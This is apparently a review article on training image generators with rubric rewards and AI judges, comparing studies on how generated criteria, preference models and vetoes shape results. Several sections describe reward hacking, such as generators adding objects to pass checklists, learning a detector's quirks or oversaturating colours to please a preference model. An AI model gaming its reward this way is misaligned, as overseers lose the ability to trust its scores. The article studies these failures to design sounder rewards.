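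RubricRL, from November 2025, trains image generators with a rubric as the only reward. For each prompt, o4-mini writes several sets of ten criteria. Feng and colleagues shuffle the aspects listed in its instructions, such as object count and legible text, so that the same ones don't always come first. They pool the criteria, discard unclear ones and have o4-mini select the ten most important. o4-mini then judges each image against those ten, and the reward is the mean of its verdicts. The paper also describes weights that adapt to the prompt, but its formula counts all ten criteria equally.

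They trained four generators with this reward and with six others, keeping the rest of the training the same. The table shows scores on GenEval, the benchmark that uses an object detector:

| Generator | Before training | With the best rival reward | With RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8B model based on Phi-3 | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.847 |
| 0.5B model based on Qwen2.5 | 0.524 | 0.573 | 0.601 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.909 |
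| FLUX.1-dev | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.897 |

Of the rewards compared with RubricRL, CLIPScore worked best for the 3.8B model. Training Qwen-Image on HPS v2, a 2023 preference model, lowered its GenEval score to 0.794. RubricRL's training didn't use GenEval's detector, so the gains can't just be high scores from o4-mini, the model that supplied the training rewards. But GenEval checks only objects, counts, colours and positions, so it doesn't measure whether the images became more attractive or realistic.

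For the 3.8B model, training also beat selecting images with the same judge. Feng and colleagues had the untrained model make eight images per prompt and kept the four with the highest rubric scores. Those images scored 0.793, compared with 0.847 after training. Keeping only the best image instead of half of them might have narrowed the gap. For the 0.5B model, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.595 and 0.601.

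The 0.5B model didn't get better at counting, scoring 0.250 on counting prompts before training and 0.247 afterwards. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which miscounted overlapping zebras and intertwined bicycles in poor images. But selection with the same judge raised the counting score to 0.375, so its verdicts must have contained some useful information about numbers, and its mistakes are probably not the whole explanation.

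*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training on a reward from GenEval's detector, using prompts that weren't in the training data. For single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colours, the original generator produced at least one correct image in 32 attempts for 347 of 353 prompts. Training mainly made correct images more frequent for these prompts. One image from the trained generator was as likely to be correct as the best of 4 to 10 from the original.

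By contrast, training raised the share of correct images for spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", from 16 to 94 percent. Even 128 attempts by the untrained generator didn't match one by the trained generator. This is surprising because a group of images that all fail a criterion contains no successful example to learn from. Zhang and Liu attribute the improvement to successes on other prompts, which teach the generator to take account of words like "left of" and so help with prompts it had never got right.

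The choice of training prompts also affects the results. *Lens* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a reward like RubricRL's to finish training a new Microsoft generator. GPT-4.1 writes ten criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini judges the image on those and on a fixed eleventh, which requires the image to be structurally coherent and physically plausible. A teapot with two spouts should fail the eleventh even if the prompt doesn't mention spouts. The generator scored 0.930 on GenEval after training with all 8,406 prompts and 0.916 with a quarter of them. Leaving out the prompts that ask for written text lowered its average score on a text-rendering benchmark from 0.869 to 0.832.

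*APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of prompts. Before each round of training, GPT-4.1-mini judges the generator's images for 120 test prompts, and GPT-5.4 writes new training prompts that target the weakest abilities. GPT-4.1-mini then writes the criteria for those prompts and supplies the reward. If GPT-4.1-mini consistently misses extra fingers, they won't show up as a weakness, lead to new prompts or lower the reward.

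### Judging all the samples together

Tencent's WeChat Vision team uses a rubric as one of several rewards in training *WeLM-Image* (November 2026), an image generator for its WeChat app. A model writes a rubric for each prompt before any images are generated. It draws on a prepared pool of criteria about objects, counts, relations, written text, style and things the prompt rules out, and gives more weight to what matters most in the prompt. Every image for that prompt is then scored against the same rubric, which avoids the problem of criteria changing between comparisons.

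The judge sees all the images for a prompt together and gives a verdict, with evidence, on each criterion for each image. The team chose this because separate calls can apply the same criterion more or less strictly, and small differences are easier to see when the images are compared together. But a verdict may then depend on the other images. For example, a watercolour with four apples could pass a criterion that requires three if the other images have seven.

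Three other rewards cover beauty, written text and naturalness. Their weights depend on the type of prompt, so text counts for more on a poster than in a portrait. The rules for scoring text also depend on the prompt. If text is optional, an image loses points only when its text is wrong or illegible, but if text doesn't belong in the image, it loses points for any visible text.

For image editing, the team uses a gate:

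r = P × (0.4 + 0.4C + 0.2Q)

P measures how well the edit follows the instruction, C how well it preserves the rest of the image, and Q its visual quality, each from 0 to 1. An edit that scores 0.4 for following the instruction and 1 for everything else gets 0.4. The weighted average used to filter Pico-Banana-400K would give it 0.76. With the gate, a model can no longer easily earn a high reward by returning the original image almost unchanged.

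The finished model ranked first among the downloadable models tested on two image-generation benchmarks. But those results also reflect its architecture, training data and later distillation, so they aren't evidence for the rubric reward in particular.

### What generators learn from a single reward

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with one reward at a time, without others to balance it. The reward came from the preference model HPS, an object detector, or a VLM trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The generator generally improved on the reward it was trained with and on similar measures, but got worse on others.

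Training on HPS also led to vivid, oversaturated colours, while training on the detector or the VLM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. With every reward, the generator produced structural faults such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly.

The rewards failed to prevent these faults because they hardly detected them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound and one faulty image for the same prompt. HPS gave the sound image a higher score in 53 percent of pairs, close to chance, and the detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

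Their remedy is in effect a single criterion, used for every prompt. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and use the probability of "no" as the reward. After they refined the wording automatically with about 200 labelled images, the question reached 80 percent accuracy on the pairs. When they added this reward to HPS in training, GPT-4o's rating of the 1B generator's realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its rating for aesthetics fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

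A generator can improve overall despite reward hacking. Even when HPS was the only reward, GPT-4o rated the 1B generator's images higher after training than before for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The 7B generator started from a higher level, and its ratings for consistency and realism fell. An incomplete reward probably does more harm to a stronger generator.

### Arena's combined reward

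The largest study of the question came in October 2026 from Arena, the voting website behind Arena-T2I Hard. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, two strong generators that anyone can download. Their reward has three main parts:

- *Preference* comes from a model trained on about 5 million votes between images from more than 100 generators. It gives one score per image, as PickScore does.
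- *Faithfulness* is the share of "yes" answers to a checklist with dependencies, as in Arena-T2I Hard. There are about 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts.
- *Constraints* are about 26,000 questions that mostly concern things the image should not contain or change.

Gemini models write the questions and Qwen3.6-27B answers them, so the rubric writer and the judge are different models.

The constraint questions penalise unwanted additions that the faithfulness checklist misses. When a prompt leaves little room for additions, these questions always include a general one about prominent objects, scenery or decoration that the user didn't request. An image for the apple prompt would fail that question if it showed a bowl of pears behind the plate.

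In practice, the two checklists overlap. In one published example, the prompt asks for a round YouTube logo with no background. Three of the five questions on its constraint checklist repeat requirements from the faithfulness checklist: the channel's name, the round shape and the plain background. An image that gets one of these wrong loses points on both checklists.

Constraint questions don't suit every prompt. If someone asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding flowers is a reasonable choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore sorts the prompts into three groups:

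| Label | Example | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" | 3,140 |
| Neutral | Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, including the Space Needle, a ferry and Pike Place Market | 4,443 |
| Open | "cat in red moccasins" | 2,405 |

The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not without seeing Gemini's labels, and their labels matched Gemini's 89.5 percent of the time. Gemini labelled 120 of the prompts strict, and the researchers disagreed with it on 20 of them. On those 20, the generator would lose reward for additions that the researchers considered acceptable.

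As in Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues normalise each score separately, but they use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch instead of one prompt's images. They then add the parts with equal weight:

R = p + f + g × c

Here p is preference, f is faithfulness and c is the constraint score. The gate g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest.

Each part of the reward corrects a failure that the others allow. When Ban and colleagues trained on preference alone, the generator added generic decoration and increasingly ignored requested content. Training on faithfulness alone washed out detail and could remove the requested scenery. With both, the generator followed prompts better but sometimes added objects that made the questions easier to pass. For example, when a prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also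 put a solid wooden horse on the table.

That horse reflects a flaw in the criteria more than in the judge. A question about whether a toy horse is visible gets a correct "yes", but the checklist also needs a question about whether the toys are made only of steam. Applying the constraint questions to every prompt removed many such additions, but also removed harmless background detail, leaving one subject on a plain white background.

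### Taking reward away with a veto

Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases in which FLUX.2-dev did badly after training with all three parts, and found two remaining failures. The model sometimes added garbled text, such as nonsense lettering on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when a prompt asked for another style. For example, a scene in the manner of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's book illustrator, came out looking like a photograph.

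They wrote a fixed detector question for each failure. For garbled text, the judge checks a single image. For photorealism, it compares the image with one that the untrained generator made from the same prompt, because style drift is hard to judge from one picture. The judge compares the two images in both orders to reduce position bias. A separate check turns the photorealism detector off for prompts that ask for a photograph.

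A detector can't add to the reward. It can only cancel a positive preference score:

p′ = p − v × max(p, 0)

The value of v is 1 if any applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A fault changes a preference score of 1.5 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. The rest of the reward stays the same.

Here is how the veto could affect two images for the apple prompt, with invented scores:

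| | Looks like a photograph | Looks like a watercolour |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Faithfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Constraints | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total without the veto | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Preference after the veto | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total with the veto | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The veto gives the watercolour a higher reward than the photographic image. Without it, training would favour the photographic image, because its high preference score would make up for the wrong style.

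Ban and colleagues avoid adding a fourth reward for images that pass the detectors because it would give the generator something new to exploit. Even a dull image could earn that reward by containing no text. The added reward could also give rare faults too much weight. If nine images in ten pass a detector, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so after normalisation a failing image would score (0 − 0.9) / 0.3 = −3 on that reward, which could outweigh everything else about the image.

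### What each part contributed

To measure the effect on FLUX.2-dev, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the trained and untrained generators' images for 1,000 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 repeated the comparisons. A win rate above 50 percent means that the judge preferred the trained generator:

| Reward used in training | Win rate, Gemini (%) | Win rate, GPT-5.4 (%) |
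|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, with constraints on all prompts | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| The same, with detectors as vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| The same, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6 | 47.3 |
| Final generator | 66.0 | 57.2 |

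Gemini and GPT-5.4 both judged FLUX.2-dev clearly worse after training on the faithfulness checklist alone. Scores went up in RubricRL, where a rubric was also the only reward, but the two results may not conflict, because RubricRL's criteria can also cover beauty and realism, and GenEval wouldn't show whether images had lost detail. For FLUX.2-dev, the faithfulness questions were useful mainly in combination with a preference reward. Training on preference alone brought no improvement according to Gemini and a decline according to GPT-5.4.

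The benefit of the constraint questions is less certain. Adding them for strict prompts raised the win rate from 58.9 to 64.2 percent with Gemini as judge, but only from 55.7 to 56.1 percent with GPT-5.4. The gain was also small, from 55.6 to 56.3 percent, on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2 that were not used to choose the generator. Ban and colleagues suggest that the extra criteria help less on these prompts because they are simpler. When they used PickScore instead of their own preference model, however, the gain with GPT-5.4 as judge was large, from 53.7 to 61.1 percent.

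Using the detectors as vetoes gave a Gemini win rate of 63.5 percent, compared with 52.6 percent when they were used as an added reward. Leaving the detectors out gave 64.2 percent, so the vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate. They did change which comparisons the generator won, with more of its wins coming from following the prompt (16 percent, up from 9) and from clean text (9 percent, up from 3).

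Ban and colleagues averaged the weight changes from training with and without vetoes because the two versions had different strengths. The resulting final generator had a win rate of 66.0 percent, compared with 64.4 percent from averaging two versions from the same training run. The final generator's 95 percent confidence interval (63.5 to 68.3 percent) overlaps with that of the version without vetoes (61.7 to 66.6 percent), so the gain from averaging may be small.

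Training the preference model on more votes also helped. The version with constraints on strict prompts had a Gemini win rate of 53.7 percent with about 10,000 votes, 60.7 percent with 100,000 and 64.2 percent with the full set. Developers without that many votes can still get much of the benefit. The complete method reached 61.5 percent with PickScore and only 1,000 training prompts.

Training damaged Ideogram 4's ability to write text, so Ban and colleagues added a reward that compares the text in the image with the text requested. With rewards for preference and faithfulness, Gemini preferred the trained generator only 40.1 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 preferred it 57.9 percent of the time. Adding constraints on strict prompts raised these rates to 55.3 and 62.3 percent.

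### AI judges, object detectors and people

The AI judges' results are the most detailed evidence but the least independent. Gemini models wrote the questions and labelled the prompts, and another Gemini model compared the images. Ban and colleagues also used that model's verdicts to choose the best of five versions from each training run, and they report results on the same 1,000 prompts they used for that choice. This probably makes the Gemini figures somewhat too high. GPT-5.4, which was not used to write the questions, label the prompts or choose the versions, gave the final generator a win rate almost nine points lower.

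GenEval's detector is stronger evidence for claims about objects, at least when the generator wasn't trained on it. *GenEval* (2023) reported that the detector agreed with people 83 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88 percent of the time. Newer images have exposed more of its mistakes. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images the detector had failed and judged 190 of them correct. That is another AI's opinion, and the review didn't cover images the detector had passed, but it suggests that small differences between generators that score above 0.9 may mean little.

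The detector's scoring rule can also be too lenient. Zhang and Liu point out that the official rule accepts an image with at least the requested number of each object, so an image with two benches can pass when the prompt asks for one. When they required exact numbers, the score of untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 0.64 to 0.51, and that of the trained version fell from 0.94 to 0.91. Training therefore raised the score by 0.40 under the stricter rule, compared with 0.30 under the official one.

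A generator trained on the detector can also learn the detector's quirks. When asked for a purple bear, Stable Diffusion drew a purple toy, which the detector rejected because it classified the toy as a teddy bear. When trained without the usual penalty for moving too far from the original generator, the model learned to draw the kind of bear the detector accepted, but always in the same pale style.

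People's votes are the best evidence that the images improved overall. For RubricRL, users chose among images from generators trained with different rewards for 100 prompts and picked RubricRL's most often. Arena's test was much closer to ordinary use. Visitors to its website compared images without knowing which generator had made them, and the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the original. On the Elo scale, a lead of 69 points corresponds to an expected win rate of:

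1 / (1 + 10^(−69/400)) = 0.60

This is between the 57 percent from GPT-5.4 and the 66 percent from Gemini. The version without vetoes or averaging had already reached 1190, and the remaining 12 points are within the margin of error. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53 percent against the original. The original was already the highest-rated downloadable model on Arena's leaderboard, so training extended its lead.

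The votes can't show how much of the improvement comes from the criteria. The preference model had learned from millions of earlier votes on the same website, so part of the gain may come from a closer match with the tastes of the site's visitors. In the live vote, Ban and colleagues entered only versions trained with both preference and rubrics, so there was no version of FLUX.2-dev trained on preference alone to compare them with.

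Ban and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two generators and trained each version with a single random seed, so another run might give different results. They didn't test the generators as part of AI agents that work in several steps. No one checked the 182,000 faithfulness questions by hand, so wrong criteria may have influenced the training without showing up in the judge's scores.

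## Do AI judges write the right criteria?

A wrong criterion is hard to notice during training because scores can rise even when the outputs don't improve. To find it, someone has to examine the rubric or compare it with a better one.

### What makes a criterion good

For the apple prompt, a good criterion has to be correct ("exactly three apples" rather than "at least three"), relevant to what the user wants, and checkable from the image, unlike "the apples taste sweet". The rubric as a whole should be complete, covering every important fault, and should separate better outputs from worse ones. "The image shows apples" is correct, relevant and checkable, but it does little to distinguish between images from a modern generator, because nearly all of them pass.

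Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, want a rubric to be informative, comprehensive and free of repetition. They derive an upper limit on the probability that a rubric picks the wrong one of two outputs:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−E² / 2V)

E is the weighted sum of how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better output, and V is the variance of the criteria's combined errors. Informative criteria raise E, and overlapping criteria raise V because their errors cancel out less. Ten equally informative criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, by the formula for a panel of judges that share mistakes. The limit also assumes that every criterion favours the better output on average, which generated criteria don't always do.

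### Generated and human criteria compared

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a judge loses by writing its own criteria. The test covers only text. The judge sees a request and two answers, and has to pick the one people preferred.

They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections and deliberately kept hard ones. Some requests have unstated requirements. For example, an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon. In other pairs, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. For each request, two annotators separately wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the resulting rubrics have four to six criteria.

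Each judge then worked with no rubric, with one it wrote from the request, and with the human one. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
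| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges did better when they wrote their own rubrics, but human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. Without a rubric, two judges did worse than guessing, which is possible because the benchmark over-represents pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The figures therefore overstate how often these judges would be wrong on ordinary pairs.

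A smaller experiment separates wrong criteria from wrong verdicts. Two people and a Gemini model judged the same 100 pairs, once with the human rubrics and once with rubrics that Gemini had written:

| Who applied the rubric | Human rubric (%) | Gemini's rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 61 |
| Gemini | 83 | 54 |

Switching to Gemini's criteria lowered performance by 31 points for human judges and 29 points for Gemini. Switching from human judges to Gemini lowered it by only 7 to 9 points. On these pairs, poor criteria therefore lowered performance more than three times as much as poor judging.

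The generated rubrics often missed requirements that the request implied. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this and state which cases it covered. The generated rubric required a particular software library and programming style. With that rubric, the judge accepted an answer that claimed to handle every case and rejected one that was honest about its limits.

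Generated rubrics worked worst on requests that a model should refuse. Judges using them were right on only 25 to 39 percent of the safety pairs, compared with 89 to 95 percent for judges using human rubrics. In one example, the generated criteria checked whether the answer supplied the inappropriate details the user wanted, so a correct refusal failed.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with human ones. The best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered 53.8 percent of the human criteria. Between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human one. The researchers call these criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, because a short human list can omit valid criteria and the matching rules were strict.

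Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0 percent with four generated rubrics per request and 46.8 percent with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with just two criteria picked at random from the human rubric.

### The errors that remain with human criteria

Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong on about 15 percent of pairs. Some of these pairs may have no clear answer. With the human rubrics in the 100-pair experiment, people were wrong on 8 percent of pairs and Gemini on 17 percent, so perhaps half of the remaining errors aren't specific to AI judges.

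In other cases, the judge treated an essential requirement as optional. One rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide this, but chose B for its better explanation. Another rubric required a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. The judge found that both answers failed this requirement and chose the one that passed more of the other criteria. A gate on the essential criteria would have prevented the mistake about the code and rejected both quarterback answers. Judges also tended not to reject an answer when the rubric implied that they should.

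Sometimes both answers passed every criterion, and the judge made up an extra reason to prefer one. Zhang and colleagues count this as a judging error, but it is at least partly a flaw in the rubric, which couldn't separate the two answers.

### Learning criteria from the hardest pairs

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) almost closed the gap on RubricBench without human-written criteria for each request. They think models write poor rubrics because the models describe good answers in general, with criteria such as clarity that most answers meet. Their system looks for criteria that separate two similar answers. The name comes from support vector machines, which classify examples using a boundary that depends on the hardest cases.

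The system learns from about 36,600 preference pairs in three rounds:

1. GPT-OSS-120B sees a preferred and a rejected answer and proposes criteria that tell them apart. The system collects these in a bank, which ends up with about 1,000 criteria.
2. A small neural network learns which criteria matter for which kind of request, and each criterion gets an overall weight.
3. The system finds pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right. GPT-OSS-120B writes new answers for these requests that are plausible but slightly worse than the preferred one, and then proposes criteria to catch the difference.
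4. The system removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful.

For a new request, it picks six criteria from the bank before the judge sees any answers. It then compares answers a and b as follows:

F = α₁w₁d₁ + … + α₆w₆d₆

Here α is a criterion's importance for this request and w is its overall weight. The value of d starts at 1 if only a passes, −1 if only b passes and 0 if they get the same verdict. It then goes up by 0.25 if the judge thinks a does better on that criterion, or down by 0.25 if it thinks b does. If F is positive, a wins.

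Suppose only answer a does what the user asked (α = 0.6, w = 2). Both answers have a clear structure, but b's is slightly better (α = 0.4, w = 1). If no other criterion matters, F = 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.4, so a wins.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench was 82.8 percent using the bank, 59.0 percent using the judge's own rubrics, and 83.1 percent using human rubrics. With four judges that had no part in creating the bank, accuracy using it was 77.4 to 82.4 percent.

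When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent. It fell less, to 73.5 percent, when they asked for criteria that describe a good answer instead of criteria that separate two answers. Much of the improvement therefore comes from knowing which criteria should decide a comparison. AutoRubric-T2I also learns weights and adds rules for image pairs it misjudges, but it applies the same weights to every prompt.

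Support Vector Rubrics is weakest on safety, where it reached 83.8 percent on RubricBench, compared with 92.5 percent for human rubrics. The difference is only about seven pairs, but the weakness also shows up in other tests. On the safety part of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.4 percent with no rubric and 82.8 percent with the learned criteria. On RewardBench 2, its safety score fell from 83.3 to 72.4 percent. One likely reason is that the training pairs cover general requests, code, science and several languages, but have no separate safety category.

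Nearly equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the system learned the human criteria. On 26.8 percent of the pairs, only one of the two rubrics led to the right answer, and each did so about equally often. In one case, a user wanted a self-introduction polished. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised text. The training pairs also come from HelpSteer3, one of the collections RubricBench draws on. Sun and colleagues removed examples whose text overlapped with the benchmarks, but the remaining examples may still reflect the same annotators' tastes.

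### Rubrics that lower accuracy

A generated rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues give a striking example in their survey, a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6 to 42.9 percent. The figures come from Shen and colleagues, who tested two judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on PPE, a large set of people's choices between chatbot answers:

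| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined by their method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written without sample answers caused the harm. Including sample answers removed most or all of it, though three of the four results stayed slightly below those with no rubric. The full method starts from eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet into narrower ones. It discards any criterion that favours a weak model's answer over a strong model's, removes duplicates and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree. The comparison of models is only a rough guide, since it can discard a valid criterion that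 the weaker model happens to meet.

These results seem to contradict RubricBench, where rubrics written from the request alone helped every judge. The kind of pair being judged may explain part of the difference. Even a mediocre rubric can help a judge misled by superficial qualities, because it directs the judge to the request, but the same rubric can lower accuracy when the judge's overall impression is already reliable. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 percent on three general benchmarks without a rubric and 78.5 percent with its own. This explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell even though it started barely above chance.

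### Finding faults and guiding improvement

A rubric can be good enough to detect bad answers but still be a poor target for training. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested this with 105 health questions for which experts had written rubrics. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question and then edited its answer, changing as little as possible, to pass every criterion in a generated rubric. The researchers measured how much the answer improved by the experts' criteria:

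Q = (net number of expert criteria that changed from fail to pass) / (number that failed before)

Q is 0.25 if an answer first failed four expert criteria and then three. Rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B led to no improvement, and those from Anthropic's Opus 5 led to an improvement that was statistically significant but small. When the model instead edited its answers to fail the generated criteria, the expert scores fell substantially. Generated rubrics may therefore be more useful for detecting that a system has got worse than for improving it, at least when the answers are already good.

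Comparing the wording of rubrics would not have revealed this, and the results depend heavily on how a match is defined. Skalnes and colleagues measured the overlap between generated and expert rubrics on a scale from 0 to 1, and found about 0.5 with one definition and 0.1 with a stricter one. *RubricRAG* (2026) also reports that rubrics more similar to human ones don't always lead to better judging. It describes rubrics written without examples as "typically generic, under-specified", and improves them by showing the model human rubrics for similar questions.

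Rankings of whole answers show a similar weakness. In *GenRubric* (2026), eight models answered 700 questions about health, finance, law and research. The ranking of the answers under Qwen3.5-397B's rubrics had a correlation of only 0.29 with their ranking under expert rubrics.

### Different models, different criteria

Chen and colleagues argue that generated rubrics are consistent within a model but differ greatly between models, so it is a mistake to use one rubric with every judge. They cite *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), but its results are narrower. Siro and colleagues gave rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to other models and compared the scores, so they mainly measured how models apply each other's criteria.

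The result depended on the task. For everyday conversation, models using Llama's rubric agreed well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.90. For summaries of biomedical papers, most correlations were below 0.3 and some were negative, even for broad criteria such as coherence. One rubric can therefore work with several judges when they all understand the subject. The Support Vector Rubrics results support this, since its criteria worked with five different judges.

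Different models also write different criteria for the same task, as the RubricRM study found for pairs of images. Even one model's criteria can vary from run to run.

### Human criteria for images and video

All of these comparisons with human rubrics use text. The gap may be smaller for a long image prompt that spells out every detail, because much of the human advantage on RubricBench came from requirements that the request only implied. But it could be just as large for things no prompt mentions, such as that a teapot has only one spout.

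Human-written criteria for images and video also have problems. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 893 requests that call for text, images, audio, video or documents, with 7,165 criteria written by people. To test the criteria, the researchers gave three models tools for making images, audio and video. Gemini 3 Flash checked the outputs against the criteria and counted an output as correct only if it passed every one. Human annotators judged whether each output was correct without seeing the criteria.

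Because two judges can agree by luck, the table also gives Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

| Output | Agreement (%) | Scott's π | Number judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 74.4 | 0.31 | 281 |
| Audio | 73.6 | 0.45 | 284 |
| Text | 70.9 | 0.34 | 519 |
| Image | 66.5 | 0.28 | 415 |
| All | 70.8 | 0.41 | 1,499 |

Most of video's large lead over images in agreement disappears after the correction for chance. The strict scoring rule explains little of the disagreement, since even the best looser threshold raised overall agreement only to 73.2 percent.

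Patel and colleagues then examined a small sample of disagreements. Among the outputs that people accepted and the judge rejected, a few disagreements were judging errors, such as counting a title as a paragraph, and a few were matters of taste. Most arose because a request could be met in several ways and the criteria didn't cover all of them. For the teapot with the bird-shaped shadow, a criterion that requires the shadow to be on the table would fail a good image with the shadow on a wall. Having people write the criteria doesn't prevent this, because they would also have to imagine every acceptable result in advance.

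Most of the outputs that the judge accepted but people rejected were edits of an image or video that changed things they should have kept. The judge had the original file, so it could have noticed the changes. The analysis doesn't establish whether the rubrics lacked a criterion about preserving the original or the judge misapplied one.

### How much people have checked

People have checked some generated criteria for images, mostly in small samples, as with TIFA and DSG. For captions, they checked all of PerceptionRubrics' criteria. But these checks didn't measure how much more accurate the same judge would be with human-written criteria, which RubricBench measured for text.

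Nobody checked the much larger sets of criteria that Arena and RubiCap used for training. Rubrics for video also need checking, since those generated by RewardVerse's untrained model helped little.

A useful audit could cover just a random sample. If 7 percent of Arena's questions were wrong, checking 400 of them would estimate that share to within about 2.5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. Finding missing criteria takes longer, because a person has to write their own list from the prompt before looking at the generated one.

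## Do judges apply criteria correctly, and do they agree with people?

A judge can have the right criteria and still misread the picture. Researchers check how often this happens by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same outputs. A judge can do well on one measure of agreement and badly on another.

### Measures of agreement

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the output people preferred. Guessing gives 50 percent, so a judge with 75 percent accuracy is halfway between guessing and full agreement.

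Neither Spearman's nor Pearson's *correlation* requires a judge's scores to equal people's. Suppose people and a judge rate five watercolours from 1 to 5:

| Image | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.0 |
| B | 2 | 4.2 |
| C | 3 | 4.4 |
| D | 4 | 4.6 |
| E | 5 | 4.8 |

Both correlations are 1, but the judge's scores differ from people's by 1.48 points on average. A developer can rely on this judge to pick the best image. But if the developer keeps every image that the judge scores at least 4, all five will be kept, while people's scores would keep only two.

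*Chance-corrected agreement* matters most for yes/no criteria. If 95 of 100 images show apples, a judge that always answers "yes" without looking agrees with people 95 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as Scott's π, but calculates chance agreement from each rater's own share of "yes" answers. In this example, chance agreement is also 95 percent, so kappa is 0.

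Real judges show the same contrast between measures. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of generated images on a five-step scale. GPT-4o's overall verdicts had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with the researchers' verdicts, but a kappa of only 0.18. Kappa may be too strict here, because it can count "slightly better" and "much better" as a disagreement.

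### Following one criterion at a time

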